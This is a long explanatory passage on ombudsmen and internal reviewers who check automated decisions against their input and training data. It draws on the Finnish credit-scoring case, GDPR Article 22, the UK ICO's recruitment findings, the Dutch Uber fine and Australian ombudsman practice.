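# Ombudsmen for automated decisions: checking what a machine decided against the data it was given

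## What the proposal is and where it comes from

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that the decision is based on. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) lists recruitment, healthcare triage, content moderation and predictive policing among its uses. Lenders and benefit offices also use such systems. One proposal for holding the organisations behind these systems to account is to appoint ombudsmen, independent people who would take complaints about a decision, check it against the data the system received and the data its makers used to build it, and report their findings. Sweden created the office of ombudsman in 1809. In 2013, a popular book on big data introduced many readers to the suggestion that statistical software needs something similar.

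*Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an article by the Berlin-based research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes a case that illustrates the work. In July 2015 a man in his thirties, living in a sparsely populated part of Finland, tried to buy building materials online on credit. Svea Ekonomi, a finance company, refused him. When he asked why, the company said it owed him no justification. It later said it had relied on a score from an outside service, which used statistics and did not assess individual applicants.

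The applicant could not check the refusal himself, since he had never seen the scoring method. He took the matter to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a public official who oversees the law against discrimination, and the ombudsman investigated for more than a year. The company had used its own records, a register of payment defaults and a score bought from a scoring service. Neither the records nor the register showed any default by the man, so the score rested on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. Nobody had asked about his income. The scoring service had worked out how common bad credit records were in each group of the population, and on that basis gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The man would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

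The problem in this account was what the company had left out of the man's file and what the scoring service had inferred about him from other people's payment habits. Nothing in the account suggests that any fact about him was wrong, so a reviewer who looked only for mistakes in his file would have found nothing to correct.

### Rules, models and two kinds of data

How to check a decision depends on how the system was built. Louise Amoore, a geographer at Durham University, explained the main difference in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017). In a rule-based system, people write the steps, such as granting a mortgage if the applicant has a particular occupation and income. A learned model has no such list of steps. Its makers run a statistical procedure that fits the model to patterns in the records of past borrowers. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist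 at the same hearing, said that with such algorithms "you define how to learn about solving the problem", and that this makes them much harder to analyse.

Both kinds of system use input data, the information the system received about a person or case when it made its decision. Only a learned model has training data, the past examples its makers used to build it. Each example usually has a label, an outcome such as "fraud found" or "loan repaid", and the model learns to predict that label for new people.

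*Public Scrutiny of Automated Decisions*, a report by Rieke, Bogen and Robinson for the American research group Upturn and the funder Omidyar Network, uses two toy examples. The first is a program that tests whether a person is at least 21. It needs only that person's age, and a reader can verify the line of code by eye. The second is a model that predicts weight from height. It needs the heights and weights of many other people before it can predict anything. If those measurements are bad, the prediction will be bad too, even for someone whose own height is correct.

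A reviewer has two jobs. For any system, the reviewer can ask whether it had the right facts about the person, and enough of them. For a learned model, the reviewer must also ask whether the past examples and their labels were a sound basis for judging that person. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society gave the committee an example from recruitment. If a firm asks for more people like its current best staff, and those staff are old white men, it will get more old white men. The result can be unfair even when an applicant's form has no errors. A benefit formula has no past examples, so the reviewer checks the formula against the law instead.

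Real systems mix learned models with written rules. Svea Ekonomi's bought-in score was a learned model in this sense, though a crude one, since its points followed from past rates of default. But when a different Finnish official examined the same lender after another applicant complained, he found a categorical upper age limit. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, reports this in *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). An age limit is a written rule, so training data would not have helped anyone review it.

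Rule-based systems can also be hard to read. Rieke and colleagues point out that real programs can run to many thousands of lines written by many people and depend on other programs written elsewhere, so that hardly anyone can follow them.

### The ombudsman as an institution

The New Zealand Ombudsman's *Past, present and future* translates the Swedish word "ombudsman" loosely as "grievance person", but the office began as a means of royal control. In 1713 King Charles XII was in Turkey after almost thirteen years away from Sweden, and his administration at home was in disarray. He appointed a Supreme Ombudsman to see that judges and officials obeyed the law and to prosecute those who did not. After a later king was deposed, the Swedish parliament wrote its own ombudsman into the constitution of 1809. According to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's official history, *The Office was established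 in 1809*, the main purpose was to create a supervisor completely independent of the executive.

That first parliamentary ombudsman was still a prosecutor. His office received only about 8,000 complaints in its first hundred years and did much of its work by inspection. The ombudsmen gradually began to admonish officials for minor faults instead of prosecuting them, a practice that parliament recognised in 1915. Today the office mainly advises and criticises, but it keeps the power to prosecute in reserve, as the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *A Parliamentary agency* sets out.

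Finland followed in 1919 and Denmark in 1955, and it was the Danish version that spread to other countries. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsmen* (2008), an Australian history, credits much of this spread to the first Danish ombudsman, Stephan Hurwitz, who wrote and lectured widely in English about his office. New Zealand became the first English-speaking country to have an ombudsman, in 1962, and adopted the Danish emphasis on mediation rather than prosecution, according to Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia. Oosting (1999), in *The Concept and Role of the Ombudsman Throughout the World*, counted ten countries with a national ombudsman in 1973 and twenty-one in 1983. By 2001 there were about 110, according to the Human Rights Ombudsman of Slovenia's *Origin of ombudsman institutions in the world*.

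These are public ombudsmen, offices created by law to investigate public bodies from outside. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman also covers private lenders. Rowat (1997), in *A Worldwide Survey of Ombudsmen*, noted a rapid growth of complaint officers calling themselves ombudsmen within the executive side of government and in private firms. Universities have ombudsmen for students and staff, and some newspapers have employed one to take up readers' complaints against the paper. A person or unit assigned by an organisation to check its own automated decisions is an internal reviewer, which raises the serious question of what protects an employee who criticises the employer.

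These offices share several features. The ombudsman is supposed to be independent of the people whose conduct is in dispute, though an employee can be so only up to a point. Complaining is free and requires no lawyer. The ombudsman investigates what happened, whereas a judge mostly weighs what the two sides present. For this purpose, the Swedish constitution gives the ombudsman access to the records of courts and authorities (Parliamentary Ombudsmen, *Instrument of Government*). The ombudsman usually then issues an opinion with a recommended remedy, which the organisation may decline to follow. Many public ombudsmen can also open an investigation without a complaint, known as an own-motion investigation.

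Because the ombudsman usually cannot compel anyone, the value of its opinion depends largely on the quality of the investigation. An opinion that only repeats what the organisation said about its software is worth very little.

### The algorithmist

The best-known version of the proposal for software comes from Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, and Kenneth Cukier, then data editor of *The Economist*. *With Big Data, we are creating artificial intelligences*, an excerpt from their 2013 book *Big Data*, begins by contrasting written rules with learned models. If an autopilot pitches a plane upwards at the wrong moment, an engineer can open the code and find out why. No one can do the same when Google Translate renders "light" as "lumière" rather than "léger", because the choice rests on statistics over billions of pages. The excerpt also describes how the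 statistician Cynthia Rudin ranked manholes for the utility Con Edison by their risk of catching fire. She used 106 predictors and could still explain the ranking to the managers. If she had used 601, most of them with a tiny weight, she would probably have struggled to explain it.

They overrate ordinary software, as Rieke and colleagues explain, but the contrast holds well enough to support their conclusion that society needs new experts, whom they call algorithmists. Algorithmists would know computer science, mathematics and statistics, and would take a vow of impartiality and confidentiality, as accountants do. They would evaluate an organisation's choice of data sources, its analytical tools and models, and its interpretation of the results. When someone disputed a decision, they could examine the algorithms, statistical methods and "datasets" behind it. The term "datasets" covers both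 the applicant's own record and the examples used to build the model, with no distinction between the two.

Algorithmists would be either external or internal. External algorithmists would review the accuracy or validity of predictions when a court or a regulation required it. They would also take companies as clients, certify products such as anti-fraud software, advise government and testify in trials. People who believed a prediction had harmed them, such as a patient refused surgery, a prisoner denied parole or a loan applicant, could consult one as they would a lawyer. Internal algorithmists would work inside an organisation, vet its analyses before launch and be the first point of contact for anyone who felt wronged. They would have to look after those people's interests as well as the organisation's.

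Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier argue mostly by analogy. Law, medicine, accounting and engineering became professions when their subjects grew too complicated for outsiders, and accountants and auditors restored confidence in the economy when the volume of financial information grew in the early twentieth century. They prefer a market of competing reviewers, partly because it might head off more intrusive regulation. They respond to doubts that a company's own employees can be impartial by pointing to existing examples. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* employed ombudsmen who often criticised their own papers in public, and German law has required companies above a certain size to designate a data-protection representative, who serves the employer but acts as an impartial reviewer.

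The analogies make the role conceivable, but they don't show that it would catch errors. The external algorithmist is also in an awkward position, earning fees from companies while also helping people appeal against companies. The authors rely on a code of conduct and the threat of lawsuits to keep the two roles separate.

They suggest that an algorithmist at the US Department of Homeland Security might have prevented the no-fly list of 2004, which was so flawed that it included Senator Kennedy. Perhaps so, but the example also partly weakens their case, because people cannot appeal against a list they have never heard of. Rieke and colleagues recall that people had been unable to board aircraft long before anyone discovered that a no-fly list existed.

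*Looking ahead to a world of data-dominated decisions* (Oram, 2013), a review on the technology publisher O'Reilly's blog, made the general point within months of the book's appearance that many decisions happen in the background and the people affected never learn of them. People don't find out, for example, that a marketer decided not to offer them a good deal. A reviewer who waits for complaints will never see such cases. The objection is strong, and it applies equally to the algorithmist and to an ombudsman who relies on complaints. It has less force against an office that inspects without waiting for complaints, as the Swedish one did for most of the nineteenth century.

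Oram also reported that Brigitte Piniewski, a physician, thought the job too big for one person. She said an algorithmist would need statistics, enough physics, biology and so on to notice when a result is obviously absurd, and a scepticism that may not be teachable. In her view, the whole organisation needs that scepticism. Her doubt supports giving the job to a team or an office instead of a lone expert, and national ombudsmen already have offices. Oram thought both kinds of algorithmist worth having and compared the internal one to an ombudsman. He expected little from making banks or insurers publish their methods, since people would game them. He preferred to let individuals see the data about themselves and bring evidence in their favour to an outside reviewer.

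UWCISA's *Auditing the Algorithm* (2014), a blog post from an information-assurance centre at the University of Waterloo in Canada, suggested a role for accountants in which ordinary audit firms could examine an algorithm against an "AlgoTrust" standard without being specialists in algorithms. It also noted that before anyone can review the decisions, someone has to define a "wrong" decision objectively enough to audit, and then say how many wrong ones are too many.

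### From a right to an explanation to a third party

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, passed in 2016 and took effect in 2018. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) argued that the GDPR promised general information about how a system functions, but not the reasons for a particular decision. Many commentators had said the law would entitle people to an explanation of any automated decision about them, which seemed a simpler remedy. But in Germany and Austria, whose rules had the best reputation, companies had usually had to hand over only general information.

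The three authors therefore wanted someone else to examine the algorithms. In ITPro's *Calls for watchdog to prevent AI discrimination*, Sandra Wachter asks for "a trusted third party, perhaps a regulatory or supervisory body" with the power to audit them. Such a body could see what a company will not show its customers, so trade secrets would no longer prevent a review. This is a good argument for any kind of confidential reviewer, but it doesn't establish whether the reviewer's decisions should be advisory or binding.

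In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. That ruling weakens the legal premise of the 2017 paper. It has much less effect on Edwards and Veale's argument in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), because they asked what a person could do with an explanation after getting one.

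Edwards and Veale thought a right to an explanation would often do little to help. The individual has to notice a problem, demand the explanation, understand it and then fight. Few people had ever used their existing right to see the data that companies hold on them, and those who used it effectively were mainly journalists and insiders. Even a perfect explanation of one decision comes after the harm, and it may not reveal bias, which may show up only across all the system's decisions. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right on paper gives the illusion of a remedy, much as an unread privacy policy gives the illusion of consent.

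The Finnish applicant, for example, asked for reasons and got very little, and a public office needed more than a year to establish how the score worked. In a statement on the case published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the Finnish ombudsman added that other lenders apparently scored people in similar ways. Their customers could have complained as well. The ombudsman called the outcome the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending.

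Edwards and Veale looked instead to bodies that act for many people at once. The GDPR lets people mandate an organisation to complain on their behalf, and permits member states to let organisations act without a mandate, which is close to letting a charity investigate on its own initiative. Such bodies would need access to training data, input data, outputs and models. Edwards and Veale doubted that courts would order this soon, because they knew of no reported British case in which a court had made a party disclose the source code of a decision-support system. They also criticised the existing privacy authorities as badly underfunded and staffed by lawyers and civil servants with little technical understanding. An ombudsman's office could easily have the same weaknesses. Their history of privacy seals is also evidence against relying on algorithmists who work for fees. Certifiers funded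 by their members were slow to punish them, and one of the largest, TrustE, had a record of overlooking major data breaches.

### Neighbouring roles

Several other people may examine an automated decision, and proposals often run them together with the ombudsman.

| Role | When it acts | Who sets it going | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | After the decision | A complainant, or the ombudsman | An opinion and a recommended remedy |
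| Human approver | Before the decision takes effect | The organisation's own procedure | Approval, or a different decision |
| Commissioned auditor | Before launch or at intervals | Whoever orders the audit | A report, often against a standard |
| Regulator | Before or after | A complaint, or the regulator | Binding orders, sometimes fines |
| Court | After a dispute arises | A party to the dispute | A binding judgment |

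The human approver is the easiest to mistake for an ombudsman. An approver can override the system's result, replacing it with another, but works case by case and often in a hurry. Approvers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Amoore told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that scores can make it harder for a doctor or a border guard to decide against the algorithm. An ombudsman reviews the decision later, with more time, but can reconstruct only what the organisation has kept. This makes it important to keep a decision log, the stored record of what the system received, which version ran, what it returned and what staff then did.

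The title "ombudsman" is a poor guide to what an office can do. In 2019 Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to change how it assessed creditworthiness. Because he could issue that order and had opened part of the inquiry on his own initiative, he belongs with the regulators in the table. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman could not issue such an order to the same company. When attempts at a settlement failed, that office had to ask a tribunal to act, and in 2018 the tribunal prohibited the scoring practice and backed the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000. The company said it would appeal but did not. FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor, later cited the ruling when it reminded banks that they are responsible for the lawfulness of their lending decisions even when they buy the score from someone else.

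## Reviewers employed inside the organisation

A person who disputes an automated decision usually has to start with the organisation that made it. An internal reviewer can open the file the same day, question the people who run the system and correct a wrong result without waiting for a regulator or a court. But the reviewer's salary comes from the organisation whose mistakes a review may expose.

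### The steps of a review

Suppose a graduate applies for a job, software rates her "red" on a scale of red, amber and green, and the employer rejects her. The review starts when she objects, so she has to know that software was involved and that she can ask for a person to look again. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites research by the Dutch data protection authority in which nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. The rejection letter is the obvious place to tell applicants. Whoever receives the objection needs the authority to open a case without the recruiting team's permission, and to suspend the decision if waiting would do harm. A driver who can't log in to a ride-hailing platform for a few weeks loses all income from it during that time, while a job applicant who waits as long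 may miss one vacancy.

The reviewer then takes a copy of the decision log that nobody can alter. For a rule-based system, the copy must include the rules in force on the day of the decision. For a learned model, it must identify the exact version and any settings the employer chose, because the maker may since have retrained the model, and the new version could score the same person differently. The reviewer should do this within a day or so, before routine deletion or an update destroys the evidence. This requires authority over the IT department and often over a supplier. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) warns American banks that they might not receive the code, data or methodology behind a product they buy. An employer in the same position has to secure access in the contract, before the first dispute.

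Someone who neither ran the system nor made the original decision now reviews the case. With a rule-based system, the reviewer can work through the rules by hand, compare the result with the system's, and then check the rules against the law or policy behind them. With a learned model, running the same data again will normally return the same score, which shows only that the log is accurate. The reviewer therefore has to judge what the score was meant to estimate, in this case whether the graduate can do the job, from her CV, her answers and whatever she adds in her objection. It makes sense to form that judgement before looking at the score, given the risk of automation bias.

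Reviewing decisions on request takes staff time, but much less than involving a person in every decision. *Key findings*, part of a 2026 recruitment report by the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take more than 800 hours. If one rejected applicant in fifty objected and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take about 100 hours.

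Authority matters most at the next step, when the reviewer upholds or overrides the result. A reviewer who can only send the case back for another run will get the same answer from the same data, and one who needs the recruiting team's consent to override can only give advice. Similar questions about authority arise in internal appeals against an automated tool that assesses older Australians for care. After an override, the organisation also has to correct the result everywhere it was sent. If the system has already passed a suspicion of fraud to another department, that department's records need correcting too.

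An override helps one person, but the same fault may have affected everyone the system scored in the same way. The reviewer therefore has to record what went wrong and how often, and report repeated faults to the manager responsible for the system. If that manager does nothing, the reviewer needs to be able to take the matter to the board, with a right to a written answer by a fixed date. The record should also cover undisputed decisions, since a handful of objections may not reveal bias. The ICO found only a few employers that regularly reviewed their results for bias. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO now expects employers to test regularly, including through monthly bias reviews.

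### The legal right to a human

European law already requires part of this procedure. Article 22 of the GDPR bans decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 12 gives the organisation a month to tell the person what it has done about such a request, and up to two more if the case is complex.

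These provisions cover the objection, the review and the response. Article 22 sets no standard for the reviewer's seniority or independence, and it doesn't require anyone to preserve the record unchanged or to tell the board when a fault recurs.

Article 22 doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision before it takes effect, because the decision is then not solely automated. If a person looks at it only afterwards, on request, it was still an automated decision, and the organisation needed one of the three exceptions to make it lawfully, even if it offers an appeal.

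Organisations therefore have a strong incentive to say that a person was involved, and regulators have had to define what counts as involvement. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the person must be able to exercise real influence before the decision applies, and must have the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. Clicking "reject" because the score is low doesn't qualify, and neither does helping to design the system, because designers finish their work long before the software scores any particular applicant. The Dutch authority took a similar position in a draft published for consultation in 2025. According to PPC Land, the draft requires assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when the case warrants.

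The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the idea of meaningful involvement into statute through a new Article 22A, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act also removed most of the ban. The law firm Kingsley Napley explains that, since 5 February 2026, organisations may automate such decisions as long as they provide safeguards and a right to challenge. The old restrictions still apply only where a decision draws on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. *When the computer says no*, by the law firm Blake Morgan, lists the safeguards as openness about the use of automation, an opportunity to contest the decision and human review on request.

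The change makes the internal reviewer more important in Britain. Employers used to have to justify automating a decision at all, but now the main protection for most applicants is the review they can ask for afterwards. The EU may make a similar change. A European Commission proposal of November 2025 would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions for automated decisions. According to PPC Land, it would let an organisation decide by automated means alone even when a human could have made the decision.

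### What British employers were doing

The ICO published its recruitment report on 31 March 2026. The summary, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main conclusion is that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

Most of the employers told the ICO that their software only supported decisions. A typical tool scores each candidate for "fit". These scores often combine the two kinds of system, because software analyses a candidate's written answers or test results while the recruiter sets the weight given to qualities such as adaptability. A hiring manager then sees the scores on a dashboard and picks who goes through, so a human formally makes every decision.

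The ICO's case study of a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green shows how limited human review can be. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Within the same process, a person can therefore assess the successful candidates while only software assesses some of the rejected ones, who have the most reason to object.

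The employers who misjudged their own process had also left out the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions. Their privacy notices often described the tools only in general terms or referred candidates to a supplier's policy. But many had an ordinary procedure for contesting a hiring decision and getting a person to look at it, which the ICO called a good basis to build on. The ICO gives employers a choice between real human involvement in every decision about every candidate and treating the process as automated, with the safeguards in place. Many employers with thousands of applicants will presumably find the safeguards cheaper.

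The ICO acknowledges the limits of its evidence. The employers volunteered, and the exercise was neither an audit nor an investigation. The ICO studied processes, not outcomes, so it can't say how many people employers wrongly rejected or whether a careful manager would have chosen differently. Its findings are consistent with a survey it cites, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff reported that they automated rejections entirely. The survey came from Zinc, which runs background checks on job applicants, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

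Many employers begin with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and use simple rule-based software to remove anyone who gives the wrong answer. In the ICO's view, the result isn't a "decision", because the software enforces a fixed rule without evaluating anyone. The applicant therefore has no right to human review under these provisions. This leaves a gap in protection when the question is unclear or the rule is wrong. Someone who misreads a badly worded question, or whose foreign qualification doesn't fit the form, loses the job just as someone with a low score does.

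### What the Dutch authority held against Uber

Uber, the ride-hailing company, received the largest penalty so far for automated decisions about people. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reported for Reuters that the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), reached its decision on 17 August 2026. The AP confirmed it four days later. The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, is dated 8 October, so some accounts place the fine in that month.

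Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, for example when the software concluded that a driver had taken a detour to raise the fare. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ones to permanent deactivation. The AP found that Uber had fully automated these decisions and had told drivers too little about it. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, the French privacy regulator that worked with the AP on the case, gives the reason as "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

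Because the AP found that no human took part, it did not need to say how much human involvement would have been enough. The decision is good authority for the view that software alone may not cut off someone's income, but it gives little guidance on cases where a manager glances at a red score and clicks to confirm it. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first, which implies that a chance to appeal afterwards would not have been enough.

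Uber disputes the facts as well as the amount. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and ways to challenge a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also said only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has issued a final ruling. A complete decision log would settle much of the argument, because it would show whether any employee opened a driver's file before the account closed.

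The decision also fits poorly with the ICO's view of fixed rules. According to PPC Land, Uber's software acted when a driver crossed a threshold. Closing an account because a rating has fallen too low is a very simple rule, but the AP still treated it as an automated decision. One could reply that customer ratings evaluate a driver's work, whereas a question about the right to work involves no evaluation. Even so, an organisation operating in both jurisdictions would be unwise to exempt its written rules from review.

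The case was also slow. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020, and the AP ruled on the deactivations six years later. A competent reviewer inside Uber with access to the logs could have found out in a few days whether a human was looking at the cases.

### The conflict of interest

Suppose such a reviewer had raised the alarm in 2019. To fix the problem, the company would have had to hire people to look at cases and tolerate some fraud while they did so. Regulators could also have demanded the written report, and drivers' lawyers could have used it as evidence. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the drivers, is now preparing a class action. Even an honest employee who thinks this through has a good reason to restore one driver's account and write nothing about the system, because the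 single case is easy to fix and reporting the general problem would make trouble for everyone they work with.

Existing law and practice offer three ways to contain this conflict: protecting the reviewer's job, separating the reviewer from the people who built the system, and requiring the organisation to keep written records.

The data protection officer is the clearest example of job protection. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier cited the German version of this post, and the GDPR has since spread a version of it across the EU. Public authorities must have one, as must organisations whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. Under Article 38 the employer may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and must have the necessary resources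 and access to the data. Anyone can ask the officer how the organisation uses their data. In the X-FAB Dresden case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the officer cannot also hold a post that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, so the head of the department that runs a scoring system cannot be the officer.

These are strong protections for the officer, but they don't oblige management to follow the officer's advice. The officer's tasks are to inform, advise and monitor, and nothing in Article 38 lets the officer override a decision about a driver or a job applicant. The officer's remit is also limited to data protection law, so it may not cover a refusal that used accurate data lawfully, even if the refusal was badly wrong about the person.

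In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another American bank regulator, issued guidance known as SR 11-7, in which they told banks to have their models validated, generally by people who had not built them, did not use them and had no stake in whether they passed. The aim was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find a model's weaknesses and have enough influence to get them fixed. This is closer to what an internal reviewer of decisions needs than anything in Article 38, because it combines independence with technical skill and influence.

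On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's text keeps effective challenge and still calls for independence, expertise and the standing to bring about change. It mentions conflicts of interest between the staff who develop models and those who validate them, but ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This gives a bank more room to argue that a formal separation is unnecessary. Banks can also ignore the guidance at less risk, because the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Management Solutions' *SR26-2 revised guide on MRM* (2026), a consultancy's comparison of the two texts, notes that the 2011 version had no size threshold,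 whereas the new one is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time.

Even the strictest validation protects the bank first. The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A model that wrongly turns away a few hundred reliable borrowers may cost the bank very little, so a validator following that definition has little reason to object. The validator examines the model and normally hears no complaints from the people it scored. The guidance also leaves out generative AI and simple rule-based software, so it would probably not cover a written age limit like the one at Svea Ekonomi, even though that limit shut out applicants.

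In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom then worked at Google, proposed an internal audit that runs alongside the development of an AI system and ends before launch. The auditors set the scope and consider whom the system could harm, map the people involved in building it, collect the documents, test the system, then weigh the risks and decide what to recommend. Each stage produces written documents, including descriptions of the model and its training data. The method borrows from aviation and medical devices, where engineers list the ways a part might fail before anyone depends on it.

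Such a file would help a reviewer who later handles a complaint, because it would show what the developers knew about the training data and which risks they accepted. But management still decides whether to launch and whether anyone outside will read the audit, and the procedure gives the auditors no protection like that of Article 38. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, led Google's AI ethics team. Both had left the company by early 2021 after a dispute that began with a different paper. Google said that Gebru had resigned, which she denied, and that it had dismissed Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct. The dispute shows why employees who criticise their company might want legal protection, although it wasn't about an internal audit.

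None of these arrangements gives the reviewer power over an individual case. An organisation that wanted a credible internal reviewer could combine the data protection officer's security of employment, the bank validator's distance from the developers and a right to the audit file, but it would also have to add the authority to override decisions. Management would still control the reviewer's budget and decide whether to publish the findings, and only an external reviewer could be free of that control.

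In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI developers to host third-party evaluators within their companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who answer to another employer may find it easier to deliver bad news, though much depends on what they can see and publish. They test how a model behaves across many situations, and a bad result might delay its release, whereas a reviewer in this procedure starts with one person's file and asks whether the outcome was right for that person. A model can pass every test and still reject the graduate because the employer gave it the wrong CV.

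## How a public ombudsman investigates an automated system

A public ombudsman isn't paid by the organisation under review, and officials usually have a legal duty to answer the ombudsman's questions. But the ombudsman often investigates months or years after the decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which oversees Australia's federal departments, has recently investigated two automated systems, one that cancelled unemployment benefits and one that decides how much home care older people can get. Because both are rule-based, much of the work was comparing the software with the law it is meant to apply.

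### How a case starts

Most cases begin with a complaint from someone who has already tried the agency itself. Others begin when a member of parliament, another watchdog or the agency refers a problem. The ombudsman may also be able to open an own-motion investigation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Managing Complaints* says these investigations usually cover large programmes, so they can help more people than a single complaint would.

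The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Work Practice Manual*, an internal guide for investigators, describes where topics for investigation come from. Complaints may show a trend, though even one complaint can point to a wider fault. Staff may notice a problem in the news, or an agency may report itself. Staff then often write a paper that compares possible topics and roughly estimates how long each investigation would take, and the Ombudsman chooses what to investigate.

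### Why complaints are a poor guide to errors

Suppose a benefits agency decides 1,000 cases in each of two groups, and its software gets 100 wrong in each. People in one group are used to official letters and know that an ombudsman exists, and 20 of the 100 complain. In the other group, many people have no fixed address or speak little English, and only 2 complain. The software's error rate is the same for both groups, but judging by complaints alone, it would seem ten times as high in the first. If the ombudsman corrects all 22 decisions, 178 wrong ones remain, 98 of them in the group that hardly complained.

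An ombudsman with own-motion power can ask for all 2,000 decisions, or for a random sample. A sample of 100 from each group would turn up about ten errors in each, which is close to the true error rate. In a rule-based system, a faulty rule affects everyone who meets its conditions, so once investigators find the rule, the agency can search its database for those people, including the ones who never complained.

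Even an ombudsman who can investigate without a complaint may never notice a system that harms only people who keep quiet, if the ombudsman chooses topics from complaint trends and news stories. Finding such a system requires inspecting some programmes that show no sign of trouble.

Countries disagree about whether an ombudsman should be able to start an investigation without a complaint. When Britain created its parliamentary ombudsman in 1967, it required a complaint from a member of the public, sent through a member of parliament. Wales and Northern Ireland have since given their own ombudsmen the power to start cases. One argument against this power is that a long investigation of one programme takes staff away from people who are waiting for an answer to their own complaint. Another is that auditors and regulators already examine whole programmes. An ombudsman who chooses the topics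 also risks looking political.

These are stronger reasons to limit how often an ombudsman uses the power, and to require a published explanation for each choice, than to withhold the power. An auditor may find that a programme runs on time and within budget without checking whether it treated people lawfully.

### From the first questions to a published opinion

The Australian investigators may begin with preliminary inquiries, which help them decide what to ask. When they open the investigation, they notify the agency and send it written requests for information. The Ombudsman Act 1976 allows the Ombudsman to compel people to produce documents and answer questions. For an automated system, a useful request would cover the law and its amendments, the instructions to staff, the business rules the programmers worked from, and any test results. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests meeting to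 go through the questions, since this can improve the answers, but warns staff not to let the agency influence the scope of the investigation.

Documents don't always show how people use a system in practice, so investigators may also interview staff. The manual recommends open questions, such as asking about someone's experience of a process instead of asking them to agree that it doesn't work. It also advises keeping senior managers out of a group interview if their presence might stop junior staff from speaking frankly. This is especially useful when investigating software, because the person who enters the data may notice absurd-looking results that a manager can't see in the monthly totals.

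The investigators can then compare the law, the policy and the system. The law sets out what officials must or may decide. Policy staff turn it into instructions, and programmers turn the instructions into rules that a computer can follow. An error can enter at either step. Suppose the law allows a late claim if there was a good reason for the delay, but the staff manual requires staff to refuse all claims after 28 days, and the software does the same. Because the software matches the manual, a tester will find the error only by checking the software against the law.

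Before publication, the office sends the agency a read-only draft. The agency may point out factual errors and respond to the recommendations, but it may not negotiate the findings. The final report gives the Ombudsman's opinion, which under the Act can be that an action was contrary to law, unreasonable or unjust. The Ombudsman can also criticise an action that followed the law if the law is unreasonable, which is useful when software correctly applies a bad rule. The Ombudsman can't reverse the decision or order the agency to change the system. The agency says which recommendations it accepts, and the reports on unemployment benefits include its reply at the back.

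### Benefits that stopped automatically

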